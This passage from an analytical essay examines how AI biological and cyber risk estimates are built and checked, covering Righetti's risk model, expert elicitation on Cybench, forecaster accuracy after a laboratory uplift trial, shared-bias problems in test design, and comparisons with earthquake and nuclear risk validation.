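|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
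| Could make a virus in a laboratory ($L$) | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would also succeed outside it ($O$) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to attack | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The last row adds up to about 0.0077 attacks a year. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly risk is 0.15%. (His summary table labels $O$ as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the body of his report defines it as a success rate.)

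Righetti then supposes that future trials produce two findings. In the first, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a live influenza virus from start to finish within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Based on the first finding, he raises the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. He also assumes that AI would double the success rate of biologists with doctorates and raise the third group's rate to 1%. People in the two less expert groups would be twice as likely to try, knowing that their chances had improved. He leaves $O$ unchanged. AI would help with planning but would also bring less able people through the laboratory stage, and he expects these two effects to roughly cancel out.

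With these changes, the product is about 1.1%. Righetti reports 1.05%, which comes from a simulation that draws each input from a range of plausible values. In the simulation, median expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase he values at about $100 billion.

Making the changes one at a time shows where the increase comes from:

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly risk of an epidemic |
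|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Laboratory success of science graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success rises in the other two groups | 0.68% |
| People without biology doctorates become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

Only about a third of the increase follows directly from the trial result. Nearly half comes from the assumption that more people would try, which neither model tests nor laboratory trials can check.

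Righetti acknowledges that he has little evidence on how many people would try. Over 30 years, he counts about two past cases of science graduates who might have switched to epidemic agents, which implies 0.01 attempts per million people a year. His comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents implies about 0.1. Forecasters in the institute's survey gave answers of up to 100, some of which he finds unreasonably high. He settles on 0.03 for science graduates, with a plausible range from 0.003 to 0.3. Because the model multiplies its inputs, an estimate of attempts that is ten times too high for every group makes the final risk estimate ten times too high.

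Righetti writes that he raised $O$ for novices to 50%, reasoning that anyone who had managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable, but his table has 26%. Using 50% for both of the less expert groups would raise the risk in the AI scenario from 1.1% to almost 2%.

Righetti's model is more useful for comparisons than for absolute levels. His 90% range runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI capabilities and from 0.15% to about 13% with them. The overlap between these ranges doesn't cast doubt on whether the risk would rise, because the two scenarios share some assumptions. If he has overestimated the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, for instance, the error affects both scenarios and the ratio of about seven to one stays the same. That ratio still depends on his guesses about how much AI would help each group and encourage people to try.

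The model also helps to interpret the laboratory trials. Righetti assumes that about a third of people who work for a month would keep going for three months, and only 8% for a year. Forecasters in the survey gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and a 7% chance after a year. On these figures, 63% of the graduates' successes without AI would come from people willing to work for at least a year. To raise the total much, AI would have to help the many who would otherwise give up within a few months. An eight-week trial is therefore a reasonable way to look for a dangerous effect.

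The eight-week Active Site trial found no such effect. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference between its groups. Mid-2025 models therefore seem to have produced less than the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, at least on the trial's three core tasks, which are not identical to the procedure he specifies.

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 0.1% without the new capabilities and 0.6% with them. Their agreement with Righetti is mildly reassuring, but they had seen his numbers. His results also resemble those of the institute's survey, but this adds little support because he co-wrote the survey and took several inputs from it.

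### Turning a hacking test into a probability

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) linked one step of a cyber attack directly to test scores. In its scenario, criminals send targeted phishing emails to a large company, install malware on its systems, and steal data or money. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, looked only at whether the criminals could write the malware and get it running. Professional forecasters in a separate study had estimated that criminals without a language model would have a 25% chance of doing this.

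The scores came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cyber security experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with the others, and revised it.

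On average, the experts estimated that the models of the time would raise an attack's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. With the more capable model, there would be 1.6 to 2.6 times as many successful attacks if nothing else about the attack changed.

These figures come from very few experts. Of the twenty invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts had 15 minutes for each puzzle and disagreed widely.

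A larger panel would make the averages more stable, but it would not solve the main problem. Validating Cybench means finding out whether success at its puzzles translates into success at crime, and the researchers asked the experts to assume an answer. The resulting curve therefore reflects how valid the experts believe the test to be. If they are wrong, fitting the curve more carefully will not correct it.

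*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), also at SaferAI, extends the approach to whole attacks. The evaluator chooses scenarios and splits each one into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each stage, and the damage. The evaluator then estimates these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI, picks indicators such as test scores, asks experts how each indicator would change the estimates, and combines everything into a range of possible yearly damage.

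The experts make those estimates using a version of the Delphi method. They estimate privately, see one another's answers and reasons, and estimate again. They don't have to agree, because the organisers average the final answers. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to show how the experts' uncertainty about individual steps combines.

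Murray, Barrett and colleagues believe that this procedure can support confident claims about the total risk. But the simulation includes only the uncertainty that the experts report. If they are all wrong in the same direction, running more simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The team is also trying out language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. That could make the method much cheaper, but a model's agreement with the experts is evidence of its accuracy only if the experts are accurate themselves.

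One advantage of a numerical forecast is that data can show it to be wrong. In the SaferAI team's example, a risk model that predicts ten times as much damage should be reviewed if the yearly damage figures don't change. This check is at least possible in cyber security, although the team acknowledges that there is little data on harm traceable to AI. It considers biological weapons a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is too loose to help here, since rejecting Righetti's figure of 1.05% a year with 95% confidence would require almost 300 years without such an epidemic.

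### Forecasts that people can already score

Some of the survey's other questions already have answers. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, a few months after they answered. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI had probably also reached another capability listed in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

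The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a similar error in a tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters that began in 2022. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and the experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

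Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on how much AI would help people in a laboratory. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the Active Site trial were known. They asked what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the medians.

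| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. The median forecaster was closer to the result than the trial's designers, who had expected even more people to finish. The forecast of 27% for the group with AI was far too high, but the forecast of 12% for the group without AI was not clearly wrong. Five of the 76 people in the group without AI finished, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 15%.

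Virologists were the least accurate about how many people would finish, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was for them as beginners. But the groups were small, and the virologists' forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's, either for people with AI (P = 0.065) or for people without it (P = 0.179). The virologists also predicted the smallest proportional gain from AI, which was closer to the actual ratio than any other group's prediction in the table. This trial is therefore not a good reason to dismiss virologists' forecasts of uplift.

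Together, the errors suggest that forecasters overestimated how closely test scores match practical help. Models reached a high virology score years earlier than expected, and then models of the same generation, including o3, helped novices less than expected. The forecasts came from two different panels, so the same people may not have made both mistakes. The errors still give a reason to doubt the 1.5% forecast, because experts who imagined a model that could match a top team of virologists in 2026 probably also imagined that it would greatly help a beginner.

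Righetti reports that experts in an older survey, published in 2005 by the office of the American senator Richard Lugar, gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. That is about 13% a year, over 40 times the 0.3% in the recent survey, though for a much broader class of events. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. Whether the forecast failed depends on how broadly "attack" is defined, since a crude release of an industrial chemical might count. Even a clear miss would be weak evidence against the experts, because they had also given a 50% chance of no attack.

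### Two surveys that both arrived at 0.3%

Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the probability of a large outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier survey. After the forecasters learned the trial's results, 65 of the 77 answered again, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

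The two figures of 0.3% look like a replication, but they answer different questions:

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in 2028 | More than 100,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths, or at least $1 trillion in damage |
| Whose median | 46 experts | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists |
| Event in the conditional question | AI achieves a stated capability in early 2026 | A repeat of the trial in 2026 gives a stated result |

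The second definition also covers an outbreak that kills fewer people but does enormous economic damage, and it explicitly includes laboratory accidents. Anyone answering both questions consistently should therefore give the second event at least as high a probability as the first.

The difference matters for a natural criticism of conditional forecasts, which is that the experts do not seem to have acted on their own. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% once AI matches the virologists must think there is at most a 20% chance that AI will do so in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once o3 had matched the virologists, that person should have raised their forecast to about 1.5%, but the median in the second survey, later in 2025, was still 0.3%.

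That conclusion would be premature, because the members of the second panel had never made the earlier forecast. Even someone who had made it could have good reasons to depart from it. A forecaster who expected no model to reach the threshold until after 2030 probably pictured a much more powerful system than o3. After seeing o3 pass, that forecaster could reasonably decide that the test was easier than it had seemed, or that it measured something less dangerous. The institute could find out by asking the first panel what risk its members now see, and why. If most of them stayed near 0.3%, developers would have little reason to rely on similar conditional forecasts about the next test.

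### What accuracy on checkable questions is worth

Ideally, people who predict test scores and trial results well would also predict epidemics well. Parry and colleagues applied this idea by singling out the 15 forecasters who had been most accurate about the trial. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, and it fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. These differences are small compared with the disagreement within the whole panel. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference.

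The tournament that began in 2022 provides a broader check, since 38 of its 172 questions now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought catastrophes were before 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts had been more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion had hardly changed either group's views. The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions with known outcomes, so their scores do not show which group is right about the long run.

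The scores may be a poor measure of skill at judging rare disasters. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always answers "almost certainly not" does well on such questions until the event occurs.

An accurate forecast of one step in a chain also leaves the other steps uncertain. A forecaster who predicted the laboratory trial perfectly would know a lot about $L$ in Righetti's model. But the trial did not measure $R$, and Righetti's plausible range for $R$ among science graduates covers a factor of 100. Two people could therefore agree exactly about what novices can do in the laboratory and still differ a hundredfold about the risk those novices pose.

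For the same reason, lowering the estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% may have been a sensible response to the trial, even though its results surprised most of the forecasters. The trial tested novices, but in Righetti's figures, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without further help from AI. The second survey's question also covered accidents. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters revised their estimates of what novices could do far more than their estimates of an outbreak, which makes sense if they think other obstacles matter too.

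Their conditional forecasts fit this reading. The median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if a repeat of the trial found that 5% of people succeed with AI, 0.7% if it found 25%, and 1.3% if it found 50%. These points lie close to a straight line, and extending it to zero gives a risk of about 0.2% if no novice succeeded. So the forecasters seem to attribute most of the present risk to something other than novices with chatbots.

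Parry and colleagues also report greater consensus among the forecasters after the trial. This may be partly because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results. People often move towards a group's view once they learn it, which narrows the range of answers even if the group is wrong.

The forecasters also predict that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. In a group of 77 people, that would be about five and eight finishers, a difference too small to detect reliably. If 19 people finished, or about 25%, the forecasters would have underestimated AI's help this time, after overestimating it in the first trial. By their own account, they should then roughly double their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, provided the group without AI stayed near 5%.

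## When the same experts write, grade and validate the tests

The first forecasting survey asked experts how much riskier the world would be if AI matched top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio built that test around troubleshooting because it thought good troubleshooting advice could help an attacker. An expert who shares this view will say that a high score means danger, whether or not the view is correct. The forecast then looks like independent evidence for the test, although both may rest on the same belief about where attackers get stuck.

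The same experts can hold a threat model, write tasks from it, decide which answers are correct, and later advise a developer on whether high scores are dangerous. Peppin and colleagues argue that finding out whether AI raises biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. When the same experts fill all these roles, nobody tests the threat model behind their tasks.

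### How a shared mistake raises agreement

Suppose evaluators give many models a test, and an expert rates the risk of each one. The score $S$ and the rating $R$ both equal the model's true hazard $T$ plus an error:

$S = T + e_1, \qquad R = T + e_2$

The errors are independent, and $T$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ each have a variance of 1. $S$ and $R$ then have a variance of 2 each, and the only thing they share is $T$, so

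$r_{SR} = \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = 0.50, \qquad r_{ST} = \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 1}} \approx 0.71$

Now add a bias $B$, also with a variance of 1 and unrelated to $T$, to both the score and the rating. For instance, the test's writers and the expert might both overrate models that troubleshoot well and underrate models that help people obtain materials. The score and the rating now share two things, and each has a variance of 3:

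$r_{SR} = \dfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.67, \qquad r_{ST} = \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$

The test has become a worse measure of hazard, but it agrees better with the expert. Evaluators can't observe $T$, so they see only the improvement. (A bias that raised every model's score and rating by the same amount would leave these correlations unchanged, though it would still put danger thresholds in the wrong place.)

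Asking more experts doesn't help if they all share the bias:

| | Without shared bias | With shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Score and one expert's rating | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Score and the average rating of a very large panel | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Score and the rating of an outsider without the bias | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Score and true hazard | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Averaging the ratings of a large panel removes the experts' individual errors but leaves their shared bias, so the flawed test would look excellent. An outsider's ratings are more useful. If a score agrees much better with the ratings of people close to the test than with outsiders' ratings, the insiders may share a bias, or they may just know more. An outsider whose errors had twice the variance would also agree with an unbiased test at 0.41.

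### Who worked on what

Author lists, acknowledgements and funding statements show how far the main studies overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in *Latest from the FMF* that it supported both the Virology Capabilities Test and the bacterial test by Ackerman and colleagues. It also funded Active Site's laboratory trial together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention.

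| | SecureBio's part | Luca Righetti's part | AI developers' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Built it | None named | Their forum supported it |
| On-screen trial by Zhang and colleagues | Seven of the 19 authors | None named | None named |
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Four staff helped with design and operations; one of them sat on the adjudication committee | Senior author | Their forum co-funded it and had a seat on the advisory board; staff from six companies helped |
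| First survey by the Forecasting Research Institute | Two of the authors; helped to score o3 | Co-author | None named |
| Risk model by Righetti | One of the peer reviewers | Author | Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among those thanked |

Other researchers also worked on more than one of these projects. Nathaniel Li, who led the work on WMDP, co-authored the on-screen trial. Emily Soice, who led the 2023 study of students and chatbots, co-authored the forecasting survey. Righetti also thanks three of the laboratory trial's authors for discussions or interviews.

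The studies also share materials. The Virology Capabilities Test was one of the outcome measures in the on-screen trial, and Hong and colleagues used scores on it to help choose the AI models for their own trial. This was a reasonable way to find strong models, but no group in that trial worked only with low-scoring models, so it can't show whether such models would have helped less.

According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, the group also gave AI developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of their training data, and developers used this work in several leading models. If a developer filters with SecureBio's list and then reports a low score on SecureBio's test, the low score may show only that the filter removed what SecureBio considers dangerous, which might not be what an attacker needs.

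This overlap isn't evidence of bias. Few people understand both virology and language models well enough to write such a test, and the most sensitive questions can't be shared widely. Active Site also wanted models with their safety classifiers switched off, which is much easier to arrange with the developers' cooperation. Excluding everyone with a tie to SecureBio or an AI company might have made the trial more independent but also considerably worse.

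It isn't clear which way a bias would run. Developers might prefer reassuring results, while a biosecurity group might find it easier to raise money after alarming ones. Both kinds of result have been published. The laboratory trial's advisory board, on which the two funders held two of the ten seats, had the power to authorise publication and approved publication of the null result. Hong and colleagues state that funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

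Righetti consulted people who disagree with each other, including Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who thinks tacit knowledge is a major barrier, and Roger Brent, who disputes its importance. This makes it less likely that he overlooked an objection, but the numbers in his model are still his own.

Financial interests and shared beliefs also need different remedies. A reader who knows who paid for a study can allow for the funder's interests. But honest people who trained in the same field and attend the same workshops could easily share the bias in the calculation above, even without a funder.

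### Separate roles and plans fixed in advance

In the on-screen trial, the staff who collected the data could see the answers to only two tests, both public, and did not learn the results until they had finished. This kept them from steering participants towards the right answer, even unintentionally.

The laboratory trial took further precautions. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers with no part in the design or analysis collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together. The SecureBio researcher on the adjudication committee helped decide who had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis, but the committee did not know who had AI, so he could not have favoured that group. Participants did know whether they had AI, and neither trial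 could prevent their expectations from affecting how they worked.

Hiding from graders whether a person or a model wrote an answer helps much less when a written test's answer key is wrong, because they still mark the answer against that key. If the experts who wrote the test share a mistaken belief about virology, or chose questions about a skill that attackers don't need, the blinded grades will reflect that mistake.

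Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results, similarly doesn't ensure that they have chosen the right task. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial started and their detailed analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. After the trial ended, they lowered the yield that counted as success in the virus task to a fifth of the original figure, because the small volumes of material they had supplied made the first threshold unrealistic. They did this before unblinding, so they could not have picked the threshold to suit one group. Preregistration and blinding together make such a change fairly easy to trust.

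### Tests from people who disagree

People with a different threat model are more likely to notice a shared mistake about which skills matter. Ackerman and colleagues offer a partial example. They cover bacteria instead of viruses and give special weight to low-skilled attackers, who they think are more likely to attempt an attack than highly capable ones and would gain more from AI. Evaluators could run the same models on the Ackerman test and SecureBio's. If the rankings matched after adjusting for general ability, developers would have less need to settle which threat model is right, and if they differed, developers would know that their conclusion depends on the threat model.

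However, these two teams share a funder, and both think AI might help attackers enough to be worth testing, so a sceptic's test would be a more demanding comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* lists adversarial collaboration among the institute's methods, in which people who disagree design a study together and settle beforehand what each possible result would mean. SecureBio might choose a laboratory task that it expects novices to complete with a good model's help, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley might choose one that she expects them to fail even with that help. Both sides would then watch the same novices attempt both tasks.

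Outside replication is easier to arrange, but its value depends on what the outsiders repeat. The Frontier Model Forum says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the Virology Capabilities Test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam's results on the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no image. It places Beam among the strongest models on "risk-relevant virology knowledge", but warns that the test does not measure the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A second team that ran Beam on these questions could confirm its score. To check whether the knowledge is relevant to risk, the team would have to write new questions from its own threat model or see whether the scores predict something outside the test.

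### What a reporting standard can expose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. Several of them would help a reader see when the same experts have written, graded and validated a test. A developer should describe how the grading criteria came about, who graded the answers and how often the graders agreed. It should give the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and say whether it chose them before running the test. It should also describe what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong and report any notable disagreement about the results.

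Reporting disagreement among the experts may be the most useful of these. If four of ten consultants thought a test had little to do with real attacks, a report that gave only the majority view would leave out the best available warning that the other six may share a mistake. If some details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to a third party, such as a government institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

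The standard covers only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet it even if the tests are badly flawed. In their sample wording, a developer justifies a troubleshooting test by saying that its expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step towards a weapon. Those consultants could also have written the test. A brief justification like this, along with a statement of any major limitations, is enough for full credit on that point.

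Two of STREAM's eight authors work at SecureBio, and another, Righetti, wrote the checklist that STREAM grew out of. These ties don't make its criteria less sensible. A simple addition to them would be to name anyone who both vouches for a test's relevance and wrote or graded it.

### A result that surprised its designers

A physical outcome can show that all the experts were wrong. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilots, then planned their trial on the assumption that 85.5% of the participants with AI would assemble the DNA, but only 16% did. The staff checked the DNA by sequencing it, and their beliefs about AI could not change the sequence.

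Righetti and several others with ties to the tests helped produce this result. They measured something that could prove them wrong, and published it when it did. For a hazard test, such measurements probably matter more than finding evaluators with no connections to one another.

But the trial removed the reliance on expert judgment at only one point. Experts had chosen the tasks because they believed that producing a virus is an important step, and the trial did not test that belief.

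Experts can also explain away an unwelcome result. The objections to this trial are reasonable, but someone could make similar ones after almost any null result. Active Site therefore asked forecasters, before they knew the outcome, how different results would change their estimates of outbreak risk. Parry and colleagues describe this as a way to preregister the forecasters' reactions. Before the next trial, people who write hazard tests could likewise state how much more they expect novices to achieve with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one, and what result would persuade them that their test does not track uplift.

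## How earthquake, nuclear and terrorism models are checked

Seismologists, nuclear engineers and insurers also have to judge models of disasters that happen too rarely to provide enough data. They compare the models with what they can observe, such as shaking at many places at once, accidents that nearly happened, or the damage from past explosions. These checks work best for earthquakes and worst for terrorism, partly because terrorists, unlike faults, respond to defences.

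### Shaking that a town may never see

A hazard curve gives the yearly rate at which shaking at one site exceeds each level of strength. Building codes often use the level that shaking has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. If strong earthquakes arrive at random at a constant yearly rate $\lambda$, then

$1 - e^{-50\lambda} = 0.10$, so $\lambda = -\ln(0.90)/50 \approx 0.0021$

or about one event in 475 years. A stricter standard uses a 2% chance in 50 years, which is about one event in 2,475 years.

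Records from one town can't test such a figure. The town has a 90% chance of 50 quiet years if the model is right, and a 95% chance if the true rate is half as high. Seismologists therefore pool many sites. Across 1,000 independent sites, about 100 should exceed the level within 50 years if the model is right, but only about 51 if the true rate is half as high, a difference far too large to be chance. However, neighbouring towns shake in the same earthquakes, so their records aren't independent. If the 1,000 sites formed 20 clusters that always shook together, seismologists would in effect be comparing two expected events with one, and could conclude very little.

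Pooling has exposed what looks like a serious error in seismic hazard maps of Italy. *A new probabilistic shift away from seismic hazard reality in Italy?* (2014) compares the maps with about two thousand years of reported shaking. The official map for the 10% standard assigned severe shaking (intensity VIII or more, on a scale of effects on people and buildings) to 98% of the country, but the reports show it in only 42%. A European map for the 2% standard assigned extreme shaking (intensity X or more) to all of Italy, but the reports show it in less than 12%.

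The second comparison is weaker evidence against the map than it looks, because the record is shorter than the map's 2,475 years. A place has only a 55% chance of exceeding its 2,475-year level in 2,000 years, so the map implies extreme shaking in about 55% of the country, still far more than 12%. For the official 10% map, the expected share is about 97%. The historical record is surely incomplete, since an earthquake in a thinly settled valley may have left no written account. But if only 500 years' worth of shaking had reached the records, the official map's expected share would still be about 64%. The maps also give ground acceleration, and converting that to intensity adds error. On this evidence, the official map still probably overstated how often severe shaking occurs.

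### Forecasts fixed before the earthquakes

A modeller who already knows where past earthquakes struck can fit a map to them. *On the Testing of Seismicity Models* (2011) discusses a programme that avoids this, the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project in California, which aims to test and rank rival models objectively. Modellers divide the region into cells and state in advance how many earthquakes they expect in each. If a model expects $\lambda_i$ earthquakes in cell $i$ and $n_i$ occur, its score is

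$\ln L = \sum_i (n_i \ln \lambda_i - \lambda_i - \ln n_i!)$

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened.

Suppose model A forecasts eight earthquakes in the north and two in the south, model B forecasts five in each, and the actual numbers are seven and three. The result favours A by only 1.7 to 1. If all these numbers were ten times as large, it would favour A by more than 200 to 1. The method therefore needs many earthquakes, and most of those that occur in a few years will be moderate ones that do little damage.

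Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes occur from how often moderate ones do. They use the Gutenberg–Richter law, an observed pattern in which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The extrapolation can fail for a particular fault, but data from around the world support it. Nobody knows of a similar law that links the frequency of small biological crimes to that of large ones.

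### Rocks that should have fallen

In some dry regions, boulders have stood balanced on narrow bases for thousands of years. Geologists estimate how long a boulder has stood, and engineers estimate how much shaking would topple it. Together, the two estimates give an upper limit on how strongly earthquakes can have shaken the site in that time.

Suppose a rock has stood for 10,000 years and would topple in 90% of earthquakes at the local 475-year level. The hazard curve implies about 21 such earthquakes in that time, so the rock would have less than a one in a hundred million chance of still standing. Either the curve is too high or someone has misjudged the rock. Applied to the rock, the zero-event bound used earlier for AI-enabled attacks gives a rate of at most about one in 3,000 years. The bound is this low because the quiet period is 10,000 years instead of four.

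This check has weaknesses too. Nobody counts the rocks that fell, so a standing rock may have survived by chance. It may also have been steadier in the past, when soil still supported it. And a standing rock can only be evidence for weaker shaking. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (2024) similarly points out that a procedure based on the probability of geomechanical failure always lowers the hazard estimate, by an amount that depends on the model of how easily things fail.

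### How engineers calculate the risk of a nuclear accident

Nuclear engineers mainly want to know how often a reactor will suffer core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. They usually measure this as the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and reported a figure of about one in a million for a hypothetical worst case that could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value.

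Later engineers replaced the poll with a calculation. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of power from the grid, and branches according to which safety systems then work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. Suppose a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, each of its two backup generators fails to start 3% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, this path leads to core damage at a yearly rate of

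$0.03 \times 0.03^2 \times 0.1 = 2.7 \times 10^{-6}$

Engineers can start a generator hundreds of times and count the failures, so they can estimate some of these inputs well even though they have never seen the accident. But testing each generator separately will not reveal a shared cause of failure. If there is also a 0.1% chance that an event such as a flood disables both generators at once, the rate more than doubles, to about $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$.

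In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full calculation of this kind, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said the committee had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that it "greatly understated the uncertainty". He agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were.

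The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, disagreed about the Reactor Safety Study's numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study was most likely too pessimistic, and that if it was too optimistic, it was off by less than a factor of four. The NRC issued a policy statement on the review and had its staff survey how they had used the study.

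### Three accidents, or two, or five

Reactors have since run long enough to allow a rough check. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. It gives an expected count of about one, based on a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which it describes as the most conservative figure for light-water reactors (the most common type).

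The answer depends heavily on what counts as an event. The best-known accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents raises the total from three to five. Chernobyl's reactor was a different type, of Soviet design, so someone checking an estimate for light-water reactors could leave it out. The table gives the chance of seeing at least the stated number of events if the true rate were one in 10,000.

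| Events counted | In 10,000 reactor-years | In 15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Two (Three Mile Island and Fukushima) | 26% | 44% |
| Three (with Chernobyl) | 8% | 19% |
| Five (counting each Fukushima reactor) | 0.4% | 2% |

Counting five events gives a strong reason to doubt the models, but counting two gives none. The count of five treats the Fukushima reactors as independent, although one earthquake and tsunami struck all of them. Excluding Chernobyl is fair only if the operating years of similar Soviet reactors are excluded too, which would lower the expected number of accidents. Including experimental and military reactors from the 1950s would add both accidents and operating years. The most natural count is three, which suggests that the models somewhat underestimate the risk, though chance could explain the gap.

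Because meltdowns are rare, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) also count lesser accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They collected 174 accidents since 1946 and estimated that, in 2014, accidents costing at least $20 million occurred at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year. They report that nearly every statistical study of past accidents has found that engineers' calculations dramatically underestimate the risk. Specialists in those calculations reply that the method is sound but that most of the calculations have a narrow scope. Many cover only normal operation, or only faults that start inside the plant. Even if the method is sound, a regulator who treats the result of such a calculation as the plant's total risk will still underestimate it.

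Nuclear experts also object that the industry fixes weaknesses after each accident, so the old record does not describe today's plants. Wheatley and colleagues accept that the accident rate fell significantly, especially around the time of Chernobyl. They reply that people and firms insured against other risks also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in their losses. In 2015 they estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. No such accident is known to have occurred, but this is only weak evidence against a 50% forecast.

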